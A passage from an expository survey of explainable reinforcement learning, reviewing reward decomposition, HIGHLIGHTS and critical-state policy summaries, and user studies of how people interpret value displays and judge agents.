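Splitting the expected return by time step has a similar weakness. If an agent expects a reward of 0.5 at each of two steps, it may be certain to receive one point but unsure when, or it may have an independent 50% chance of a point at each step. In the second case, it has a 25% chance of receiving nothing.

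Distributional reinforcement learning captures what an expected reward leaves out by learning the probabilities of different returns. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) considers a choice between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that pays slightly more than 1 or slightly more than −1 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will always take it, even if the advantage is only 0.01. A bar chart of expected rewards, showing 0 and 0.01, would make the two options look nearly identical.

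Agents that learn these probabilities usually still choose by the average. In that case, the risk is not part of the reason for the choice, although a person deciding whether to follow the agent's advice needs to know about it. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent for which risk is part of the reason. It chooses the action with the highest value of

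U = α × average return + (1 − α) × risk measure,

where α sets the balance between the two. The risk measure can be the average of the worst returns, known as the conditional value at risk. If α is 0.75, the safe action in the table scores 5 and the risky one scores 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−40) = −6.25. The agent chooses the safe action, and a display of the two equal Q-values would omit the only thing that made the difference.

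Bellemare and colleagues point out that a distribution of returns describes the randomness in what happens to the agent, not uncertainty about the environment. An agent that has seen too few blackjack hands can learn a precise but wrong distribution. A distribution of returns therefore does not provide the confidence values that one of the HIV researchers requested from PolicyExplainer.

### Where the expectation comes from

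Decomposing the expected reward could answer much of Gary's question about the second box. A bar for each type of reward would show whether the robot expected two boxes to earn more than one at drop-off, and splitting the reward by time would show how much the discount mattered. If neither breakdown matched what happened when the robot carried two boxes, Gary would know that the estimate was wrong, but not what had led the robot's network to it.

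To explain individual predictions, Towers and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the reward expected at the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the reward expected 40 steps later depended more on the bricks. The maps do not show what the network computes from those parts of the image, such as whether it tracks the ball's direction. Like the Shapley values of a single value estimate, they explain a prediction rather than the agent's choice of action.

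The same limitation applies to the robot's puddle bar of −2.7 for going down from A. One network might produce it by detecting the puddle on E, and another by learning a fixed penalty for going down from A. As long as the puddle stays on E, both networks produce the same bar. If someone moves the puddle to C, the first network can change its estimate, but the second will still predict the same penalty for going down from A.

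## Policy summaries chosen by value

A person who knew exactly why the robot went right from A would still know little about what it does on other squares. Policy summaries cover more of an agent's behaviour by showing a few examples, and premise 4 is that examples chosen by value represent the policy. The best-known method for choosing them is *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018). Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the videos sports scouts make of players, except that they want the clips to include failures as well as successes.

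### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there, according to the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

For a car, a motorway exit gets a high score because missing it causes a long delay. A turn in a city gets a low score if the next turn would do just as well. The robot's squares have these scores, counting only moves that stay on the grid:

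| Square | Best move | Worst move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, 6.2 | down, 3.5 | 2.7 |
| B | right, 8 | left, 4.58 | 3.42 |
| C | down, 10 | left, 6.2 | 3.8 |
| D | right, 5 | up, 4.58 | 0.42 |
| E (puddle) | right, 10 | left, 3.5 | 6.5 |

The program builds the summary while the agent plays. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, it works like this:

1. The agent follows its policy, and the program remembers the last 40 states.
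2. The program calculates I(s) for each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the new score is higher than the lowest score in the summary, the program adds the new state. If the summary was already full, the lowest-scoring clip drops out.
4. Ten steps later, the program saves the last 40 states as the clip, so that viewers see what led up to the important moment and what followed.
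5. The program adds no other state until 50 steps have passed, which keeps clips from overlapping.
6. After 50 games, the program stops.

Suppose the summary has room for two clips, and states with scores of 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 arrive far enough apart for all of them to be eligible. The summary first holds 3 and 1, then 5 and 3, and finally 5 and 4. When states arrive closer together, the waiting period can exclude important ones, because any state can enter while the summary is filling up, and a much more important state 20 steps later is then ineligible. This matters little if similar situations come up again, but a rare one may be left out.

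The score is more robust than the Q-values themselves because it is the difference between two of them. Potential-based shaping can make a heatmap of the robot's values blank, but it does not change any score.

The most important moments in a game often look alike, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that adds diversity, compares a new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose a full summary of a Pacman game includes an escape from a ghost, which scores 9, and a power pill, which has the lowest score, 3. A second escape then scores 7. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pill with the second escape, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes and keeps the first, so the power pill stays in the summary.

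### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar idea. They call a state critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. PolicyExplainer ranks states by the same gap. Other researchers subtract the second-best value, particularly in games with redundant actions that the agent always rates poorly. These formulas can disagree about which states matter most:

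| Q-values of four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9, −10 | 20 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |

In the top row's state, the agent only has to avoid one terrible action, while in the bottom row's state, only one action is good. HIGHLIGHTS would rank the top state higher for inclusion in a summary, but a method based on the second-best action would rank the bottom one higher.

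Huang and colleagues also define critical states without using values. Under this definition, a state is critical if the policy strongly favours a few actions, measured by the entropy (randomness) of its action probabilities. This works only if the agent acts randomly when the choice makes little difference, since a policy that always picks one action would make every state critical. They therefore used soft actor-critic, a training method that rewards randomness, but still found the value-based definition more reliable, because the policy could exploit quirks of the environment to appear random. The drawback of the value-based definition is that its values come from the critic, so the states it identifies as critical may not be the ones in which the actor most strongly favours a few actions.

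### A danger the agent doesn't recognize

Any summary chosen by value inherits the errors in the values. Suppose an agent has two actions in each of three states, and wrongly believes that both actions in state 3 are worth 4:

| State | Estimated returns | Score | True returns | Score with true returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 3 | 6 | 9 and 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 and 5 | 2 | 7 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 4 and −10 | 14 |

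With room for two clips, the summary shows states 1 and 2, where the agent chooses correctly. State 3 should have come first, but it scores 0, the lowest possible score, because the agent mistakenly values its actions equally. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes the disastrous action half the time it reaches that state. The same mistake makes the agent dangerous in state 3 and keeps that state out of the summary. A viewer would see it only if it happened to fall within the clip around another state. A longer summary would not help much, because nearly every state in a real game scores above 0 and would be chosen first.

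Errors can also make unimportant states look important. With m worthless actions and random errors of ±1, the lowest estimate is on average as far below 0 as the highest is above it. The expected score is therefore twice the maximization bias, or

2 − 4 × (½)ᵐ.

The score is 1 for two actions, 1.75 for four and almost 2 for ten, even though the choice of action makes no difference. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the number of actions. Picking the five highest-scoring states from thousands makes the problem worse, because it favours states with large errors.

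Huang and colleagues suggest that a missing state can be a warning. Someone who knows that a red light is critical, but doesn't see one among a car's critical states, can refuse to use the car or be ready to take over at red lights. This argument works if the person sees all of the car's critical states. In a summary of five or ten states, a red light may be missing because the car's policy doesn't identify it as critical, or because the summary had no room for it.

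### States the agent never reached

A summary can miss important states even if every Q-value is correct. Square E, which has the puddle, would have the highest score of the six squares, at 6.5, because a robot that goes left from there has to come back through the water. But the robot always travels through A, B and C, so HIGHLIGHTS never calculates a score for E. The clips therefore don't show what the robot does if someone puts it down in the puddle.

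Simulating more games helps with this problem, but only slowly. If a situation comes up in one game out of 100, the chance that it never comes up in 50 games is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If it comes up in one game out of 1,000, the chance is about 95%. By contrast, HIGHLIGHTS would leave out state 3 even if an agent visited it in every game.

### Important moments are not typical moments

A summary of the most important moments can mislead a viewer who takes them as typical, even if the values are correct and the agent has visited every state. A car may spend nearly all its time on an empty road, but its most important moments are likely to be close calls.

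Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the choice of clips affects what people conclude. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Participants, who believed the players were human, watched short clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One agent was skilled. Another could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of time. Participants judged where each player needed more practice, and Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with where the agents had died. The table shows the difference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

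| Moments in the clips | Skilled agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in estimated value | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Low points in estimated value | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Half peaks, half low points | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Half common states, half rare states | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Summaries that showed only peaks in value or only low points misled people about one agent or the other. Mixing the two gave the best results for the cautious agent but the worst for the skilled one. Choosing states by how often the agent visited them worked well for both.

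The third agent had learned to avoid water so strongly that it never reached the far side of the river. No selection of clips conveyed this well. The answer key was also flawed. Because the agent never entered the river, it never died there, and people who correctly said that it needed practice on the river scored lower on accuracy.

In a pilot study reported in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) asked people to pick out a driving agent after watching a summary of its behavior. If the summary contained collisions, people tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed and lane changes. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding statistics on overall performance and a short description of what the clips show. A caption such as "these situations make up 2% of driving time" would address this mistake, although they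 did not test one.

### What people learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on Ms. Pacman agents with different amounts of training. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. They chose the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first clips from the agent's games. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved their choices further. This is good evidence that the clips help people compare agents, but weaker evidence for premise 4, because a person can tell which of two agents is better and still have a false idea of how either one usually plays.

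Huang and colleagues ran two studies of critical states. In the first, 72 people learned about an agent that plays Pong, a game in which players use paddles to return a ball. Some read only that the agent won 95% of its games. The others saw a set of critical states that was either correct or contained one deliberate error. People trusted the agent much less if they saw it take a wrong action. But leaving out a critical state, or including one that wasn't critical, did not significantly reduce their trust. An omission like that of state 3 is therefore hard to notice, even in a game as simple as Pong.

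The second study used two driving policies with similar overall safety. The better one crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Sixty people saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each, another watched a minute of driving, and a third saw random states. Everyone then rated how likely they were to take control in a series of traffic situations.

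People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control of the worse policy than of the better one. The other groups did not make this distinction. But in the seven situations where the choice of action mattered, people who had seen the critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control of either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust, but it may have been unsafe in situations where the worse policy failed. That policy failed in at least two of the seven, and the combined result doesn't show whether people held back in those two.

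In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps make the clips more informative. They showed 133 people three Pacman agents trained with different rewards: one for the usual points, one only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The clips came either from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or from randomly sampled moments, with or without a saliency map overlaid. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent than people who saw the random clips. Among those shown no saliency maps, the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV viewers were also better at choosing the stronger agent.

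Adding saliency maps made no significant difference, although some trends were promising. Most participants didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers. One participant was unsure whether an agent that looked around the whole board was better than one that focused on a small area.

Reward bars helped more. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two studies, with 127 people judging driving agents and 159 judging Pacman agents. Participants had to say which types of reward each agent prioritized. Bars improved their answers in both studies. Choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS instead of sampling them at random helped only in Pacman, and combining it with bars was no better overall than using bars with randomly sampled moments. There were possible exceptions when an agent's preferences were close:

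| What people saw | Correct about a driver that slightly preferred speed | Correct about a Pacman that slightly preferred blue ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The margins of error overlap between the bottom two rows, so it is uncertain whether HIGHLIGHTS added anything to the bars.

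The task also favoured the bars, because the researchers determined the Pacman agents' preferences partly from the Q-values that the bars displayed. The agents used a hybrid reward architecture, so a participant could read an agent's preferences correctly from the bars and still be unable to predict its actions.

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) later combined reward bars with contrastive highlights, which are clips that compare the agent's behaviour with an alternative. This combination did improve people's understanding of agents' preferences significantly more than either method alone.

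### Showing where two agents disagree

If the same states are important for two good agents and both act alike there, their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will look the same even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) therefore choose states where the agents would take different actions. Their program lets one agent play and checks which action the other would take in each state. When the actions differ, the second agent briefly plays on from that state. The program then rewinds to that state and continues with the first agent. Later, the agents swap roles.

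This can expose an error like the one in state 3. The agent that assigns both actions the same value may go right, while an agent that accounts for the danger goes left. The program then records the disagreement, even though the first agent's importance score is 0. If both agents share the error and break ties in the same way, they will agree, and the program will not record the state.

The program usually finds too many disagreements to show, so it ranks them by the final states that the two agents reach. It rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1, adds both agents' values for each final state, and takes the difference between the sums. This method can rank a sharp disagreement as unimportant. If each agent gives its own final state a value of 0.9 and the other's 0.1, both sums are 1 and the difference is 0.

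Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three Frogger agents, whose average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in all three pairs. Many who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

A second study asked 45 people about the driving styles of agents on a motorway, with mixed results. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane. That agent was rewarded for keeping its distance from other cars, not for driving in the bottom lane.

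### Choosing clips that make the agent predictable

A more direct way to address premise 4 is to choose clips that would let someone predict what the agent does elsewhere. Menkes and colleagues train a simple program to imitate the agent from a candidate set of clips, then measure how much probability it assigns to the agent's actual choices in other recorded runs. They search for the set that gives the best predictions. This version of their method doesn't need Q-values, so a false tie between two actions cannot keep a state out of the summary.

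They tested it with a car that drove well in three lanes but, in the leftmost lane, only ever accelerated or only ever slowed down. After watching five runs, 160 people decided in which of two situations they would take over from the car. Those who saw a high-scoring set of clips made better decisions than those who saw a low-scoring set (p = 0.02). The study did not compare the method with HIGHLIGHTS.

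The method favours common situations, because they contribute most to the average prediction. If state 3 makes up one in 1,000 of the agent's states, a set of clips can score well without showing it. Menkes and colleagues note that predicting a car's lane changes on an empty road does little to help someone decide when to take over.

### Starting from unfamiliar states

Placing an agent in states that it rarely or never reaches can show behaviour that ordinary runs would miss. Frost and colleagues (2022) call the resulting clips counterfactual trajectories. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as selecting starting states and letting the agent follow its policy from each one. The clips are meant to show people how the agent will behave if it meets a different mix of situations after training.

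On the six squares, this means putting the robot on E and watching it go right to the goal. The clips show what the agent actually does, which is especially useful in unfamiliar states, where its value estimates are least reliable. But what they show depends on which starting states the method selects, and a clip that starts from an impossible state may not be useful in practice. The clips are even less typical of the agent's behavior than those in a HIGHLIGHTS summary, so viewers need to know how they were chosen.

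### Letting people ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose the clips themselves. For example, a user can ask for clips of motorway driving in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded runs. In a test, 40 people without training in logic answered six multiple-choice questions about such requests, and about 90% of answers were correct on four of the questions.

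Amitai and colleagues tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find faults. They built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two examples, guessed what had triggered the change and tested their guesses with either ASQ-IT or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. An exactly correct answer earned 3 points.

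| Tool | People | Average score before using the tool | Average score after | Exactly correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The groups were small and had different starting scores, so the final averages are weak evidence of which tool is better. How people worked is more informative. ASQ-IT users could look for cases that would prove them wrong, such as a car above another car in a different lane. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users could not choose their clips, and three of the five replaced the correct answer with a more general one. They complained that the clips often showed the moments before a crash but not what had triggered the change.

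Asking for clips can also mislead users. One ASQ-IT user asked for clips that ended in lane 1, to see whether the car would get there or crash on the way. The researcher had to explain that the tool would show only runs in which the car reached the lane. Another user became more confident in a partly wrong answer by looking for evidence that confirmed it. Users also have to think of the right question, and the tool searches only recorded runs, so it cannot show the robot in the puddle.

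### Summaries in words

A written summary can describe patterns across many runs. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) recorded 50 runs of each of seven agents that moved around small grids, for example to find a key and unlock a door. It converted what each agent observed and did into text, and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo summarize the agent's behaviour. The method doesn't use the agent's values, so it avoids the errors that those values cause in HIGHLIGHTS.

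Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of six of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's points. None of them accepted the model's point that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". These figures measure agreement with people who had watched a short video, not how well the summaries would predict an agent's behavior in other situations.

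In a further study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. But when participants matched summaries to agents, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats on any of the three questions. For one agent, readers of the written summary were significantly more confident than viewers of the video, but not significantly more accurate.

Several participants liked the written summaries because they explained why the agent acted as it did. One believed the text had revealed "code that the agent is using", such as a rule to turn right at walls. The language model was given only a description of the task and a record of observations, actions and rewards, so any such rule was a guess at what would produce the behaviour. A newer model might describe the behaviour more accurately, but it would still have to guess the reasons from the same record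 alone.

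## What people infer from reward displays in controlled studies

A display can be faithful to an agent and still leave people with false beliefs about it. Testing Premise 5, that the reader draws the right conclusion from the display, therefore requires experiments on people. Asking them whether they understood, as the PolicyExplainer study did, is not enough.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

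Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what someone does. A person over-trusts an agent if they have more confidence in it, or in their own grasp of it, than its performance or their accuracy warrants. Reliance comes in only when the agent gives advice that the person can follow or refuse:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | appropriate reliance | over-reliance |
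| The person refuses it | under-reliance | appropriate refusal |

A display that makes people follow advice more often can make them less likely to reject right advice but more likely to follow wrong advice. Suppose an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Without a display, a person follows 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With a display, the person follows 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Correct responses, which include rejecting wrong advice, rise from 70 to 78, but the person now follows 90% of the wrong advice instead of 50%.

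Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many studies instead ask people to choose a label such as "confident", which doesn't specify how often an answer should be right. But confident answers should at least be right more often than unconfident ones.

### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave people a question with a known answer. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

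| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. Towers and colleagues included it to see whether people would recognise irrational behaviour.

They recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would give 25%. Everyone answered four questions for each of these explanations:

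- a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a saliency map for that action

The table combines the two most confident labels and the two least confident ones.

| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
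|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

Only the video, which showed the agent playing but gave no reasons for its actions, beat guessing for every goal. Accuracy with the video ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with 9 for the forecast, 8 for the next action and 5 for the saliency map. Guessing would produce about 5.

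The mistakes suggest that people assumed the agent had the goals they would have had themselves. When they knew only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, although each goal was correct for 100 questions. This assumption helped them when the agent was trying to survive (46.5% correct) but left them slightly below chance on the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered "eat dots" 37 times out of 100.

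### What people made of the reward forecast

The forecast is the only one of the four that displays expected reward, and its score of 34.9% was raised by one agent. Only the agent trying to lose a life had negative expected rewards. Towers and colleagues point out that the minus sign alone was enough to identify it, and people were right about this agent 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% for the other three agents, not far above guessing.

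Even the score for the easy goal is low. Someone who looked only at the sign would have got every question about that agent right. They could also have ruled it out in all the other questions and guessed among three goals, which gives an overall score of

(100% + 33% + 33% + 33%) / 4 = 50%.

The participants fell well short of this, so many of them must have missed or misread the sign. In principle, the pattern of rewards could have helped with the other goals too, since survival earns half a point at every step while energy pills and ghosts are rarer. But the forecast showed only the amounts and times of rewards, not what they were for, so a reader had to remember how many points each goal was worth and work out the goal from that.

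People were confident or very confident in 180 of their 400 answers about the forecast, and 66 of those 180 (37%) were right. They had little confidence in 88 answers, and 31 of those (35%) were right. The two rates are practically the same, so people could not tell when they had understood the forecast. With the video, confident answers were right noticeably more often than unconfident ones.

Towers and colleagues fairly describe their participants as overconfident, but of the four explanations, the numerical forecast drew the fewest confident answers and the lowest average ratings for confidence (2.94), ease of identifying the goal (2.61) and understanding. The sentence about the next action was more misleading, because people rated their understanding of it almost as highly as their understanding of the video, yet their accuracy was close to chance.

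The study has several limitations, most of which Towers and colleagues acknowledge. The survey included only four questions per explanation. Participants had to pass comprehension questions at the start but faced no attention checks later, and some said the task or the explanations confused them. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, and an agent that chases ghosts badly is hard to recognise from any display. Half the participants finished the survey within about 14 minutes, so the results describe what people learn from a brief look at an unfamiliar chart. An engineer who used such forecasts every day might do better, although prior knowledge of AI did not predict accuracy in this sample.

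*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found that bars for each type of reward clearly improved people's judgements of what an agent prioritized. Towers and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they write that related studies, including this one, agree in finding poor performance despite high confidence. The comparison was imperfect, because people with bars saw still images and people without them saw short videos. The bars also had labels such as "change lane", and people had to judge which of the labelled things the agent prioritized most, so the answer was largely on the screen. The forecast in the Ms. Pacman study had no such labels. The two results are compatible if people can recognize a reason that a display names but have trouble working one out from reward amounts.

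### Reward bars in a strategy game

Participants in the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* had to do more than read a label. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) later gave a longer analysis of the same data. The researchers built a game in which an agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them every turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. The agent learned values for six types of reward and attacked the object with the highest total, so the bars showed the values it used to choose its action.

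The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions mainly on four points: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

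People who saw both bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). No other single group did significantly better than the group with no explanation. When Anderson and colleagues combined everyone who had seen bars, with or without saliency maps, that half of the sample also did significantly better than the rest (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The combined result is evidence that bars help, but it includes the people who saw both displays, so it doesn't establish that bars are enough by themselves.

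The marking may also have favoured people who saw the bars. In the tutorial, the researchers described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and "tries to maximize its score" was one of the four points. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen bars, but some may have learned it from the tutorial rather than from the bars.

### A wrong forecast that few people noticed

This study is a rare test of whether people notice a wrong value estimate, because the bars contained a real error. The trained agent never appeared to attack a friend if it had another choice, yet its bars for damage to friends were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies.

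The cause was the training method, SARSA. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA bases its updates on the action the agent really takes next, including the random ones it tries during training. Suppose that one of the four targets is always an ally, that hitting it costs 100 points, and that one move in ten is random. Each later turn then has a 2.5% chance of hitting the ally, which costs 2.5 points on average. With a discount of 0.9, as in this experiment, the later turns together add

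−2.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = −22.5

to the bar for damage to friends, whatever the agent attacks now. Once training ends, the random moves stop and the penalty never comes, but the bar still shows it.

Such an error can affect the agent's choices as well as the display. The agent predicts more of these imaginary penalties the longer the tank survives, so it can favor an action that shortens the tank's life. The participant whose description scored highest recognized this, explaining that the agent had come to assign a positive value to its own destruction because it expected to harm its allies later.

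Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the agent's excessive aversion to penalties. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the display made the error visible. But most people who saw the bars missed it, even though they had up to eight minutes for nearly every decision.

### More information, worse predictions

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Participants predicted each move before they saw its explanation, so the predictions tested whether they could apply what they had learned from earlier displays. No group improved over the 14 decisions. In three of those decisions, the people with both displays predicted worst and the people with no explanation predicted best. One person with no explanation correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both displays tried to weigh everything they had seen.

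The bars did help people predict one counterintuitive behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless they were the only enemies on the map, because destroying a fort earned more points. Most people expected it to protect a threatened friend. In all three situations with an enemy tank, both groups that saw bars predicted better than both groups that didn't. In another situation, the agent picked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only bars predicted incorrectly.

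However, among people who received an explanation, those who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand on a standard questionnaire. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one, since at least three quarters of the people without any explanation predicted the easy moves correctly.

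### Naming the danger

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared two value displays with explanations in words. The agent had to reach a green square on a grid by going up or down around obstacles. Some of the coloured shapes along the way were dangerous, but participants did not know which ones. The researchers arranged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then tested whether participants could predict the agent's route in two more rounds.

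One group saw a heatmap of the agent's values. A second saw the average value along each route, for example 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down. A third read an "experiential explanation", for example, that the lower route passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles. The last group saw only which way the agent went.

| Explanation | People | Both predictions right | Comments called it useful | Used the kind of information it gave |
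|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 18 (86%) | 81% | 71% |
| Average values | 21 | 14 (67%) | 48% | 28% |
| Heatmap | 19 | 12 (63%) | 32% | 21% |
| None | 20 | 11 (55%) | | |

People predicted significantly better with the experiential explanations than with no explanation. The lead over the two value displays was not significant, and the lead over the average values was only four people. The paper's abstract nevertheless states without qualification that people predicted better with experiential explanations than with other standard types of explanation.

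Participants' written reasoning is more revealing than their scores. People who saw values rarely mentioned them and mostly relied on what the agent had done before or where the goal was, much like people who got no explanation. The value displays seem to have been more useless to them than misleading. This is understandable, because comparing 9.85 with 9.69 doesn't indicate that blue shapes are dangerous, which participants needed to know for the next round. The experiential explanation named the dangerous shape, so the study is a good test of whether people need that information, but not a fair comparison of words and numbers.

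The numbers were also poor examples of a value-based explanation. The agent was an actor-critic, so its value estimates did not select its moves. An average over the states on a route is also not the expected return from taking that route. Since the agent could earn at most 1 for reaching the goal and nothing along the way, 9.85 cannot be an expected return on the reward scale that Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe.

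Nor does the success of the experiential explanations prove that they were faithful. They come from extra networks, called influence predictors, each of which learns about one source of reward:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′).

Here |r| is the size of the reward from that source, ignoring its sign. The formula assumes that the agent will head straight for the source, even if it is a hazard. With the discount of 0.5 that Alabdulkarim and colleagues used, a hazard with a reward of −1 has an influence of 1 if the next move would hit it, 0.5 one move earlier and 0.25 one move before that. This measures how near the hazard is, not how likely the agent is to step on it. When the researchers combined the predictors for danger and for the goal, the combination matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was fairly strong. An explanation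 can evidently help people predict a route even when it comes from a model that often disagrees with the agent.

Participants' opinions of their explanations matched their accuracy more closely in this study than in the Ms. Pacman study. Among those who found their explanation useful, 89% got both predictions right. Self-reports can therefore be informative, but experimenters need to measure accuracy as well to know whether they are.

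### Numbers without labels

Some people infer competence from numbers they cannot interpret. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. All three used the same Q-learning agent and made the same moves. One gave reasons in sentences, one announced its actions ("I will stand still") and one displayed its Q-values as a list, with entries such as "4: 2.07117343". Nothing on the screen identified the numbers as Q-values or matched them to actions. The participants were 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no background in AI or programming.

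The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed that an algorithm or formula must have produced the numbers, and some believed they could use them to debug the robot. A few worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number. Some people without an AI background took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote that it must be intelligent "because I could not understand" its output. Overall, however, this group ranked the three robots about equally on intelligence and had less confidence in the one with numbers than in either of the others.

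Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". The participants' comments support that description, but the overall rankings do not suggest that numbers are especially persuasive. Across all five questions, which also covered friendliness and willingness to give the robot a second chance, participants ranked the robot that gave reasons first and the robot with numbers last.

The first-place ranking is just as suspect. The robots behaved identically, so nobody had grounds to think that one was more capable than another. The top-ranked robot's reasons came from a language model that the researchers had built to produce plausible rationales, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that such rationales are not guaranteed to be faithful. People therefore put the most confidence in the explanation with the weakest connection to the robot's decisions, since the robots selected their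 actions using the bare numbers, which are nearly impossible to interpret.

### From misreading to over-reliance

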